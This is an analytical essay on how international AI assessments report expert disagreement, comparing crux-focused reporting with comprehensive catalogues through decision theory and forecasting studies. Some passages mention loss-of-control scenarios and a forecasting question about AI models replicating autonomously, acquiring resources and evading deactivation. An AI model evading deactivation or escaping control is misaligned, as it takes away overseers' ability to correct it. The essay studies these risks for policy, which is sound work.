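# Reporting decision-changing disagreements or all expert views in international AI assessments

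## How international AI assessments report disagreement today

International AI assessments are reports in which experts summarise research on artificial intelligence and its risks for governments. The experts work as an assessment panel, a group mandated by governments to review evidence for policymakers. The best-known such panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The two efforts on AI are the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans its first full one for 2027. AI specialists disagree about basic matters, such as how fast AI systems will improve and how they will affect employment. No panel can give every opinion equal space, so someone has to decide which disputes policymakers will read about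 and how early in the report they will appear.

One way to choose which disagreements to report is to consider how they affect the reader's decisions. A *crux* is a disagreement whose resolution would change which option a given decision-maker should choose, a condition that decision theory can state formally. Suppose a labour ministry must either set up a retraining fund this year or wait two years for better data. Whether AI is already reducing the hiring of young workers may well be a crux for that ministry, but whether language models "understand" what they write almost certainly is not, however much researchers care about it. A *crux-focused report* presents only cruxes, or gives them much more prominence than other disagreements.

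The alternative is a *comprehensive catalogue*, which records every expert view with serious support, whether or not it bears on a known decision, and leaves readers to find the parts that matter to them. One question is whether a panel serving dozens of governments with different aims and policy options may rank disagreements by their relevance to decisions. Another is which report designs would reduce the conflict between the two approaches.

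### Who commissions, writes and reviews the two assessments

The Safety Report began at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, where the attending governments asked for a shared evidence base. The UK government, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to deliver it, and agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a long-term international home (UK government, 2025). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with a team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior academic advisers, reviewers from civil society and industry (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The countries that the report lists for the panel include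 China and India but not the United States. Panel members give only technical feedback. The writing team has full discretion over the content, and Bengio, as Chair, has ultimate responsibility for it.

The UN Panel has a more formal origin. According to the Panel's *FAQ*, the General Assembly created it through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 members from all five UN regional groups to three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, with Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) describes three months of work from a first meeting in March, including one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report mentions no round of outside review and presents itself as a baseline for later consultation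 with external experts.

Governments have no formal control over the Panel's wording, and no plenary of member states votes on its text. Under the United Nations' draft terms of reference (2025), the co-chairs would meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear views. According to a press release for a later brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The Panel's reports are still timed around political meetings. The Panel timed the preliminary report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, and the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report* links the next annual report to a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

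The two efforts also share people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the Report and members of the Panel. The Panel also cites the Safety Report several times. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker corroboration than agreement between independent assessments would be.

### What "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" requires

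The UN Panel describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It must therefore address matters that bear on governments' choices without recommending a choice. For example, it may report that nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) after its release, but it may not conclude that governments should ban such releases. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out principles and procedures for the first edition of the Safety Report, also requires neutrality on policy issues, and Bengio and colleagues write that they make no specific policy recommendations.

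Assessments vary in how strictly they keep to this. Bengio and colleagues mostly phrase policy matters as open questions, such as whether rules should govern the access and permissions that AI systems receive in different environments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closer to giving advice. It writes that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and it calls moving from content moderation to regulating system architecture the most urgent governance shift required. Some governments would dispute both statements for reasons that have little to do with science.

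The word "relevant" is the important one for reporting disagreement. Evidence has to be relevant to some decision, but the rule doesn't specify which decision, or whose, when 193 UN member states receive the same document. A panel could satisfy the rule with a short list of cruxes or a very long catalogue of disagreements.

### The Safety Report's selection and wording

The 2026 Safety Report made its largest selection by narrowing its scope. It drops four topics that the 2025 edition covered (bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright) and concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that careful analysis is especially valuable there because uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the UN Panel's broader one. Both reasons are sensible, but neither is about the decisions governments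 face. A government drafting copyright rules for AI training has to make a choice on which experts disagree, and the 2026 edition leaves that dispute to others. Under the UK government's principles, the report should cover capabilities and risks comprehensively, but only for systems within scope, and the Chair has the final say on scope.

Bengio and colleagues use a common template for the remaining topics. Each section reports what has changed since the last edition, lists "evidence gaps" for researchers and sets out "challenges for policymakers". One section covers loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It reports that some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think them implausible, because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary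 abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The evidence gaps include the difficulty of setting the threshold at which a model is dangerous enough to warrant mandatory mitigation, and the policy challenges include access and permissions.

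So a dispute, its causes and a decision all appear within a few pages. What the authors do not supply is the link between them, and the link is not obvious. A government might restrict what AI agents can do inside a power grid because ordinary malfunctions there are costly, and it would then keep the restriction whichever camp turned out to be right about extinction. For that decision the most dramatic disagreement in the section would not be a crux at all. The disagreement about deployment might be. (The report's evidence stops before December 2025; the UN Panel's September 2026 brief deals with an incident of that summer.)

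The treatment of jobs is similar. The early evidence is mixed. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI exposure or adoption and overall employment, while several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Bengio and colleagues write that some economists predict modest effects with little change in total employment, while others argue that wages and employment would fall significantly if AI surpassed people at nearly all tasks. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement in part to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cost-effectively than people, and about whether new kinds of work will appear. This is more useful than a list of camps because readers learn what evidence would change the economists' minds. But the policy challenge they describe, supporting displaced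 workers without stalling productivity growth, is the same whichever camp a government believes. They come closest to separating the two cases when they remark that slow progress and slow adoption would give workers and policymakers more time to adapt.

Bengio and colleagues go further on one dispute, which is whether gaps between what AI can do and how widely it is used will close quickly. AI coding assistants spread among software developers within one to four years of release, whereas diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Bengio and colleagues write that the disagreement "has implications for policy timing", since policies designed for rapid deployment may come too early and policies that assume slow adoption may prove insufficient. This describes a crux, though they don't use the term.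 They mention no particular policy or government, but their example shows that a panel can say how a disagreement bears on a choice without recommending anything.

Disagreement about the pace of AI progress is reported differently, through scenarios. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, worked with the Safety Report team on four scenarios for 2030. In the first, progress stalls, and AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable. In the second, progress slows, and systems become useful assistants that are weak at learning new skills. In the third, progress continues, and systems complete many professional tasks that would take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The OECD judges all four plausible and the report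 attaches no probabilities to them, so readers cannot tell whether many experts or only a few expect a given outcome. Bengio and colleagues conclude that planning across several scenarios is essential. The format helps governments look for policies that work in all four scenarios, but is much less helpful for judging a policy that works in only one.

The assessments sometimes quantify disagreement. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. These figures show how far apart the groups are, which phrases such as "experts disagree" do not.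 They also show that the forecast depends heavily on whether AI systems can outperform researchers on such projects, a narrower question that observation could settle.

### The UN Panel's selection and wording

The UN Panel has a wider remit and covers it in less depth. A press release by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists seven domains, from AI science and the economy to human rights, child safety and governance. In the executive summary, the Panel writes that it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and it introduces its closing list of seven evidence gaps as examples. These include whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, how far AI raises the risk of deliberately created pandemics, and how well existing governance instruments work. The Panel does not explain why it chose these seven.

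In Resolution 79/325, the member states limited the Panel to the non-military domain, so its report does not cover autonomous weapons. The Panel reads the limit as also excluding chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. The report therefore omits expert disagreements about military AI, even though they bear on decisions that many defence ministries face now.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreements. The disagreement it covers most fully is about the economy, where forecasts span an order of magnitude. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years. Intermediate estimates project that gross domestic product will be 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold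 while real wages fall sharply. The Panel also cites a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters about productivity growth in the United States. A footnote reports that most of the disagreement lay *within* scenarios of AI progress, meaning that people who assumed the same advance in AI still differed widely about its effects. The Panel concludes that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, "not whether AI advances".

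This seems to conflict with the Safety Report, which traces many of the economists' disagreements to how capable AI will become. The two accounts can be reconciled, since the survey looks ahead to 2030 and the Safety Report is partly about what AI will do eventually. But they would lead a finance ministry to look for different evidence, and the more specific account is in a footnote.

On other subjects, the Panel presents a single view. It states that the risk of losing control of AI agents grows significantly as developers grant them more autonomy, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. It does not mention the experts who find the extreme outcomes implausible, although the Safety Report does. All 40 members may have agreed, but the Panel's disclaimer describes only a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers therefore cannot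 tell which points lacked support or how many members withheld it.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that disagreement among 40 experts from many disciplines and regions is normal, and that the Panel's report smooths it over. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. They quote the report's disclaimer as saying that no member endorses every point, but the actual wording is weaker. It leaves readers unable to tell whether any member dissented at all, which arguably strengthens the researchers' case.

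Tucker and colleagues think that frontier AI and catastrophic risk crowd out the harms of existing systems. This complaint is weaker, because two of the seven domain chapters deal with rights, information, democracy, culture and children. Their complaint about method holds either way, because the Panel does not explain how it selected and ranked its topics. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the choices reflect a considered judgement of importance or the interests of the people who happened to take part.

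Neither assessment fully follows either approach. A comprehensive catalogue would not leave out copyright or cover only the most pressing issues, and a report focused on decision-changing disagreements would identify which decision depends on a split over human extinction. The assessments select material by whether a risk is "emerging" or an issue is "pressing", but neither criterion shows that a disagreement matters to a decision. Most governments may have no available policy that an emerging risk would affect, and every serious expert view on a pressing issue may support the same policy. Neither assessment states a test for identifying such cases.

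### Rules for recording dissent

The Safety Report has had written rules on disagreement since February 2024. The UK government's principles require reports to state clearly where consensus exists and to acknowledge "where and why" the wider expert community disagrees. For disputes inside the Expert Advisory Panel, a separate procedure has the Chair and the secretariat first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides the substance. Members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The document gives this option to panel members, who are nominated by governments and international organisations, but not to the writers or the outside reviewers. It also sets no test of relevance, so a minor objection to a definition qualifies as well as a dispute on which a law might depend.

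Whether this procedure still applies is unclear. The 2024 document limits it to the two versions of the first report and calls for a review before any further ones. The UK government last updated its page on the rules in July 2025, to revise the list of panel members. In their account of the process for the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the team considers reviewers' feedback and incorporates it "where appropriate". They don't mention footnotes or an appendix for members who still disagree.

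In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recounts how governments failed to agree on a full set of operating principles for the UN Panel. According to the article, the resulting resolution was vague and did not even specify how the Panel would arrive at its rules of procedure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had offered a more detailed design, which mentioned notes of dissenting opinions and proposed an Advisory Council that could amend and approve the report by a two-thirds majority.

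In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to publish a method for selecting priorities, handling minority positions and setting the threshold for consensus. The Panel has since issued the September brief on loss of control and a November brief, which the UN Innovation Network announced in *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Neither announcement mentions such a method, and the Panel does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026.

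## What makes a disagreement able to change a decision

Both AI assessments lack a test for whether a disagreement can change a decision, but decision theory supplies one. A disagreement is a crux if the best option under one position differs from the best option under another. Applying the test requires a decision-maker, an *option set* (the policies they are choosing between) and a way of valuing outcomes.

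"Best" here means having the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over every outcome o that might follow from option a. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the decision-maker chooses a, and U(o) measures how good it would be. Experts' disagreements affect the probabilities, while the utilities represent the decision-maker's aims, which the definition of a crux holds fixed.

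A disagreement about how much privacy a country should give up for security is not a crux in this sense. It may well decide the policy, but no evidence will settle it, and people on the two sides count as different decision-makers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Most cruxes will be disagreements about factual or causal premises.

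### A licensing decision

Suppose a government must decide whether to require licences for releasing open-weight models. Licensing imposes a burden of 10 units, mostly from paperwork and slower research, and for simplicity we assume it prevents all harm from the released models. Without licensing, the government avoids this burden but bears whatever harm follows. All the numbers are invented.

Experts disagree about two things. The *harm question* is whether release enables serious harm, and the government thinks the probability that it does is 0.4. The *severity question* is whether such harm would cost 30 or 60. The government considers these two figures equally likely, regardless of the answer to the harm question. Serious harm would therefore cost 45 on average, and unlicensed release has an expected cost of 0.4 × 45 = 18. Licensing costs 10, so the government licenses.

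If the government learns before choosing that release does enable serious harm, licensing is still best, because going without licences leads to an average loss of 45. If it learns that release does not, going without licences is better, because it leads to no loss and licensing would waste 10. The harm question is a crux because the best option depends on the answer.

A twofold disagreement among experts about the severity of harm would not change this decision. If serious harm would cause a loss of 30, the expected loss from unlicensed release is 0.4 × 30 = 12. If it would cause a loss of 60, the expected loss is 24. Both are more than 10, so the government licenses either way.

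### The value of settling a question

Whether a disagreement is a crux is a yes-or-no matter. *Value of information* measures how much the crux matters: it is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by settling a question before choosing. Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa worked with versions of the idea around 1960, and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. For a question X with possible answers x, the formula is:

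V(X) = Σ P(x) × max EU(a | x) − max EU(a)

The first term is the expected result if the decision-maker learns the answer and then picks the best option given that answer. The second is the expected result of picking the best option now. In the example, the government pays 10 if it chooses now. If it settles the harm question first, it pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.6, or 4 on average. Settling the harm question is therefore worth 10 − 4 = 6. Settling the severity question is worth 0, because the government pays 10 whatever it learns.

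The value of information is never negative, because a decision-maker can ignore an answer. It is zero exactly when a single option is best under every answer that might be true. A question therefore has positive value of information if and only if it is a crux.

Consulting an expert can be worthwhile even if the answer doesn't change the decision. In an example from the University of Illinois' *ECE 307* lecture notes, an investor who already prefers a high-risk stock hears from an infallible expert that the market will rise, and buys it. Although that forecast was useless, the expert might have predicted a fall, which could have changed the investor's choice.

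The licensing example assumes that the government is neutral towards risk, so that an expected loss of 10 is as bad as a certain loss of 10. For more cautious decision-makers, analysts can measure the value of answering a question in several ways, including the increase in expected utility and the highest price worth paying for the answer, and these measures can rank questions differently. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that the two measures always rank questions from different decisions in the same order only if the decision-makers are risk-neutral. In one example, two departments of an organisation are equally cautious about risk, but over a range of risk tolerances the first department's question ranks higher by utility and the second's ranks higher by price. An assessment panel that compared a health ministry's question with a defence ministry's would face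 this problem even if the two ministries had identical aims.

### Questions that matter only together

If licensing instead costs 50 and everything else stays the same, the government doesn't license, because unlicensed release still costs 18 on average. Learning that release enables serious harm would raise that expected cost to 45, still below 50. Learning instead that serious harm would cost 60 would raise it only to 24. Neither answer would change the choice, so each question on its own has a value of 0.

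Learning both answers can change the decision. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the government discovers that release enables serious harm and that the harm would cost 60. It then chooses licensing, which costs 50, and saves 10. Settling both questions is therefore worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. The two questions form a *joint crux* because the answers together can change the best option, but neither can alone.

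| Cost of licensing | Best choice now | Value of settling the harm question | Value of settling the severity question | Value of settling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | License | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 50 | Do not license | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(At a cost of 20 the severity question would change the choice by itself, and a third option could change the results again.)

A panel that tested disagreements one at a time would drop both questions from its report to the government with the cost of 50, and the government would lose useful information. The order in which questions are answered also matters. If research establishes that release does enable serious harm, the severity question becomes worth 5 to this government, because half the time the answer would lead it to license and save 10. A dispute that a panel rightly left out one year can therefore become a crux the next, even if the dispute itself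 and the government's options stay the same.

Checking every combination of answers soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations. A panel can reduce the work by starting with the option that currently looks worse and asking what would have to be true for it to be the better choice. In the example, licensing at a cost of 50 is better only if release enables serious harm and the harm is at the high end, so the panel can focus on those two questions.

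### Large disagreements, important questions and double cruxes

The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to whether it is a crux. Experts usually hold probabilities rather than flat answers, and at a licensing cost of 10, licensing becomes the better choice when the probability of serious harm passes 10/45, or about 22%. One group of experts might put the probability at 90% and another at 30%, but licensing is the better choice on both estimates. Two experts who say 25% and 20% would probably think they agree, yet their estimates lead to different policies. The choice between those policies matters little, though, because licensing costs 10 and unlicensed release has an expected cost of 11.25 on the first estimate and 9 on the second.

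The government can license without choosing between the camps at 90% and 30%, but it would still gain from learning whether release enables serious harm, because a definite "no" would make licensing unnecessary. A panel that calls a dispute irrelevant to a decision should therefore say whether it compared the experts' present estimates or the possible answers. The first comparison shows whether it matters whom the government believes today, and the second shows whether more research could help.

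In one survey, AI experts disagreed deeply about AI risk but showed some practical agreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, and found two clusters of belief: that future AI is a controllable tool, and that it is an agent humans may be unable to control. Respondents split on whether catastrophic risks are overstated (43% agreed) and on whether people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly (35% agreed). Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

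This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and being "concerned" doesn't require accepting a policy's drawbacks. Respondents who all endorse concern might still disagree about a licensing law. But the survey does show that readers can't infer a practical disagreement from a difference in worldview.

A disagreement's scientific importance is also a poor guide to whether it can change a decision. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research. Whether existing methods can do this would matter greatly to researchers choosing what to work on, but much less to a government deciding whether to license models that are already on the market and capable of harm.

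The word "crux" also has an older meaning in discussions of AI risk, which is easy to confuse with the one used here. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit in California, taught a technique for changing beliefs called "double crux". Two people who disagree look for an underlying claim that they also disagree about, and that would change each person's mind about the original dispute if they changed their mind about the claim. Similarly, a wiki page called *List of disagreements in AI safety* describes cruxes as the smallest set of questions that determines the answers to all the others, and treats the "most decision-relevant questions" as a separate category.

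Resolving a double crux may not change a decision. Suppose two officials put the probability of serious harm from open-weight models at 60% and 30%. They agree that if a good trial finds that the models help novices build a weapon, both will say 60%, and if it doesn't, both will say 30%. The trial would end their disagreement but would not affect a licensing decision at a cost of 10, because both figures are above the 22% threshold.

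### How well researchers have found cruxes of belief

The most systematic attempts to find cruxes about AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project from April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. The project recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

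The participants spent eight weeks looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of the answers were due by 2030. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, and they and the researchers produced some 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising ideas into forecasting questions.

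The groups barely converged. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the gap persisted, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

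The question that would most reduce the disagreement between the groups was whether the evaluator METR (then called ARC Evals), or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, knowing the answer would reduce the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5 or so, a reduction of roughly 5%.

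Questions that matched a participant's own uncertainties were a little more informative. The median concerned participant's most informative question was 5.3% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, and the median sceptic's was 9.5% as informative. But the two groups' best questions were mostly different: the concerned group's were about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of power-seeking by AI systems.

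Low figures were partly unavoidable. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because the possible future estimates must average to the present one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) adds that if a single question were likely to remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less. The essay *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often divide up the world differently, so asking everyone the same conditional questions can miss the source of the dispute.

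The institute's other study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tested a way of generating better questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to name events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The interviews yielded 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these, along with popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

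That is a large improvement, but from a low base. The superforecasters' top question, which resolved an average of 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction, was whether AI would cause more than a million unintended deaths by 2050 and the world would then fail to reduce the danger. Their best question for 2030, whether AI systems would be shutting many people out of voting, banking, housing or similar parts of life, scored 3.6%, largely because of one respondent. Some questions about 2070 scored 10% to 15% among experts who were worried about AI, but only five or six of them rated each one. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the questions in either group and warn readers not to put much weight on the rankings.

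### Why a crux of belief may not be a crux for policy

Both studies call their main measure "value of information", but it isn't the quantity that Howard defined. McCaslin and colleagues calculate how far the answer to a question c is expected to move a person's probability for the ultimate outcome U:

P(c) × KL[P(U | c), P(U)] + P(not c) × KL[P(U | not c), P(U)]

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. The researchers divide the result by the most that anyone could learn, which is the value of knowing U itself. Their formula does not include options, costs or utilities.

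A test that resolves more uncertainty can be less valuable for a decision. Take the trial of whether models help novices build a weapon, and suppose the government's current estimate is 40%. The government sees a one-in-three chance that the trial will raise its estimate to 60% and a two-in-three chance that the trial will lower it to 30%. By the institute's measure, the trial resolves about 6% of the government's uncertainty, as much as the best questions that the superforecasters rated. But at a licensing cost of 10, the trial has no value for the decision, because neither result would lead the government to drop the licences. A second test has a 10% chance of lowering the estimate to 20% and a 90% chance of raising it to about 42%. It resolves only 1.5% of the uncertainty, but it has a value of 0.1 because the government would drop the licences if its estimate fell to 20%.

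McCaslin and colleagues argue that if the ultimate outcome bears strongly on present policy, the events that predict it must also be relevant to policy, in proportion to how likely and informative they are. The example shows that relevance does not always follow that proportion. The research cycle that McCaslin and colleagues propose also continues after informative questions have been found. Forecasters estimate which policies would reduce the risk most and what those policies would cost, and policymakers then say whether the results were useful. A panel would need that later stage before it could call a question a crux for any government.

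One sceptic in the earlier study made a similar point about the central disagreement, seeing no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". If that is right, the gap that participants argued over for eight weeks is not a crux for many policies. But this depends on the policy. If a measure would prevent the catastrophe entirely, both forecasts justify it as long as it costs less than 1% of the harm. If it would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the limit falls to 0.001% of the harm under the lower forecast and 0.025% under the higher one, so the disagreement is a crux for any policy whose cost falls between those limits.

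Some of the rankings look odd from a government's point of view. For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people its members already trusted would change their minds. That is a reasonable forecasting signal, because those people would presumably have learned something important, but a ministry can't commission research on it. Six questions gave the median member of both groups no information. One of them was whether the United States would require testing of AI systems before deployment, which is a policy choice for an American regulator.

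The expected-utility formula also needs the probability of an outcome *if the government acts*, but Rosenberg and colleagues think that most participants instead considered everything that an event would reveal about the world. A forecaster who believes that strict AI rules reduce the risk might still become more worried on hearing that the United States had passed them, because only alarming developments would have led to their passage. A government that read the forecast as a prediction of its own rules' effect could get the direction of that effect wrong.

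There is little evidence on joint cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how participants would respond to several events together. McCaslin and colleagues did, for four of the superforecasters' highest-rated questions, which have 16 possible combinations of answers. Seven superforecasters worked through all 16. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction would rise to nearly 11 times its starting level if all four events happened, and fall to about a third of it if none did. The researchers did not give the task to the experts because it took so much work. In the interviews, however, the experts had often suggested combinations unprompted. Of the 25 questions about alignment, 10 joined two themes, usually by requiring both conditions to hold. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions have this form.

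Other recent work also suggests that beliefs are hard to shift. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), a study of scholars who had done research with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The forecasts about AI risk are now more than three years old, and most of the questions behind them will not resolve until 2030. As of early December 2026, the institute does not appear to have published a follow-up that asks participants which policy they would choose under each answer.

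## The case for reporting only decision-changing disagreements

A panel that can tell which disagreements are cruxes must still decide what to do with the rest. The *efficiency argument* holds that it should leave them out:

1. Policymakers read little of what panels write.
2. A disagreement that changes no choice has no value to the person choosing.
3. Long lists of disagreement do harm.
4. A panel therefore serves its readers best by reporting cruxes alone.

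The claims about reading and harm are empirical. The claim about value depends mostly on what a record of disagreement is for.

### How much policymakers read

In 2024 the UN Secretariat published more than 1,100 reports. Those for the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council now average about 11,300 words, roughly a third more than the recommended limit. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* (2025), a review by Secretary-General António Guterres, reports that nearly 65% of the 2024 reports had fewer than 2,000 downloads, while the top 5% had at least 5,500. In a briefing covered in the Cyprus Mail's *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (2025), Guterres told governments that one in five had fewer than 1,000 downloads, and that people who download a report don't necessarily read it.

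These numbers don't necessarily mean the reports failed. A thousand downloads is about five for each of the UN's 193 member states, which may be enough if the right official in each capital downloads the report. Guterres himself cautions in the United Nations review that download counts don't prove how useful a report is, because an important issue may never attract a wide audience.

The World Bank's figures are starker and need the same caution. Doemeland and Trevino (2014), in *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, counted downloads of 1,611 policy reports from the fiscal years 2008 to 2012. Nobody had downloaded 517 of them (32%), and only 13% had reached 250 downloads. But the World Bank pointed out in a blog post that several of these reports were never meant for wide circulation, and that reports meant to inform public debate drew significantly more downloads. A report that advises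 one finance ministry on one tax may need only a dozen readers. In a survey covering 113 projects, government clients said that the Bank's work had led to a change in policy, regulations or institutions in 77% of cases. That figure is probably too high, since the Bank's project leaders could choose who received the survey and many clients did not answer, but it still suggests that a report can influence policy without being widely read.

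Doemeland and Trevino also found that complex reports covering several sectors tended to get more downloads than narrow ones. This is some evidence against the idea that breadth drives readers away, although the broad reports may have dealt with bigger subjects.

The two AI assessments get far more publicity than a typical UN or World Bank report, so the more relevant question is how much of each document people read. Climate assessments are the closest comparison. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, notes that two of the IPCC's latest main reports exceed 2,000 pages and one exceeds 3,000. A finding is hard to locate if it is missing from both the summaries and the chapter where a reader would expect it.

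The summaries may also be hard to read. Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, scored them on Flesch Reading Ease, which uses sentence and word length to give easier text a higher score. The IPCC summaries averaged 20 and the hardest scored 6.7, while tabloid articles about the same reports averaged 50. They also compared drafts of eight summaries from before and after the plenary, where member governments approve the text line by line. Five became harder to read, all after tense sessions.

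A less critical study, by Katharine Mach and colleagues, found the summaries no harder to read than other science documents, including those that professional writers produce for the public, according to a press release from Carnegie Science. One of her co-authors had co-chaired an IPCC working group. Both studies could be right, because a text can be typical of science writing and still be too hard for a busy minister. Neither AI assessment goes through a plenary, so they avoid at least that source of bad prose.

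Policymakers can miss a finding even when it is short, simple and widely reported. In *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, Kenny and Geese (2025) surveyed 100 British MPs in autumn 2023 about the IPCC's finding that global emissions had to peak by 2025 to keep warming to 1.5°C. The finding had made headlines across the British press. Just under 15% of the MPs chose the right date from six options, slightly worse than guessing, and about a third said 2040 or later. The survey excluded ministers and tested only one finding, so it is weak evidence of what politicians know about other findings. Still, a panel that reports only a few decision-changing disagreements can't assume that policymakers will know them.

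Officials do say they want less detail. In *What policymakers want*, an interview study about briefs on animal disease, 12 of 14 people did not want highly detailed background and methods, although 12 did want a little background. In *Policymaker experiences with rapid response briefs to address health-system and technology questions*, only one of the Ugandan policymakers who tried short health briefs mentioned length as a large problem, but all except one were frustrated that the briefs made no recommendations. An AI panel may not make recommendations either. Telling a government which disagreement its choice depends on is probably as close as the panel can get, which is a reason to report cruxes even if length is not a problem.

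### What else a record of disagreement is for

For one person making one choice, the second premise is true almost by definition, because the value of information is zero when no answer would change the best option. But somebody has to work out whether any answer would change it, and a panel can get this wrong.

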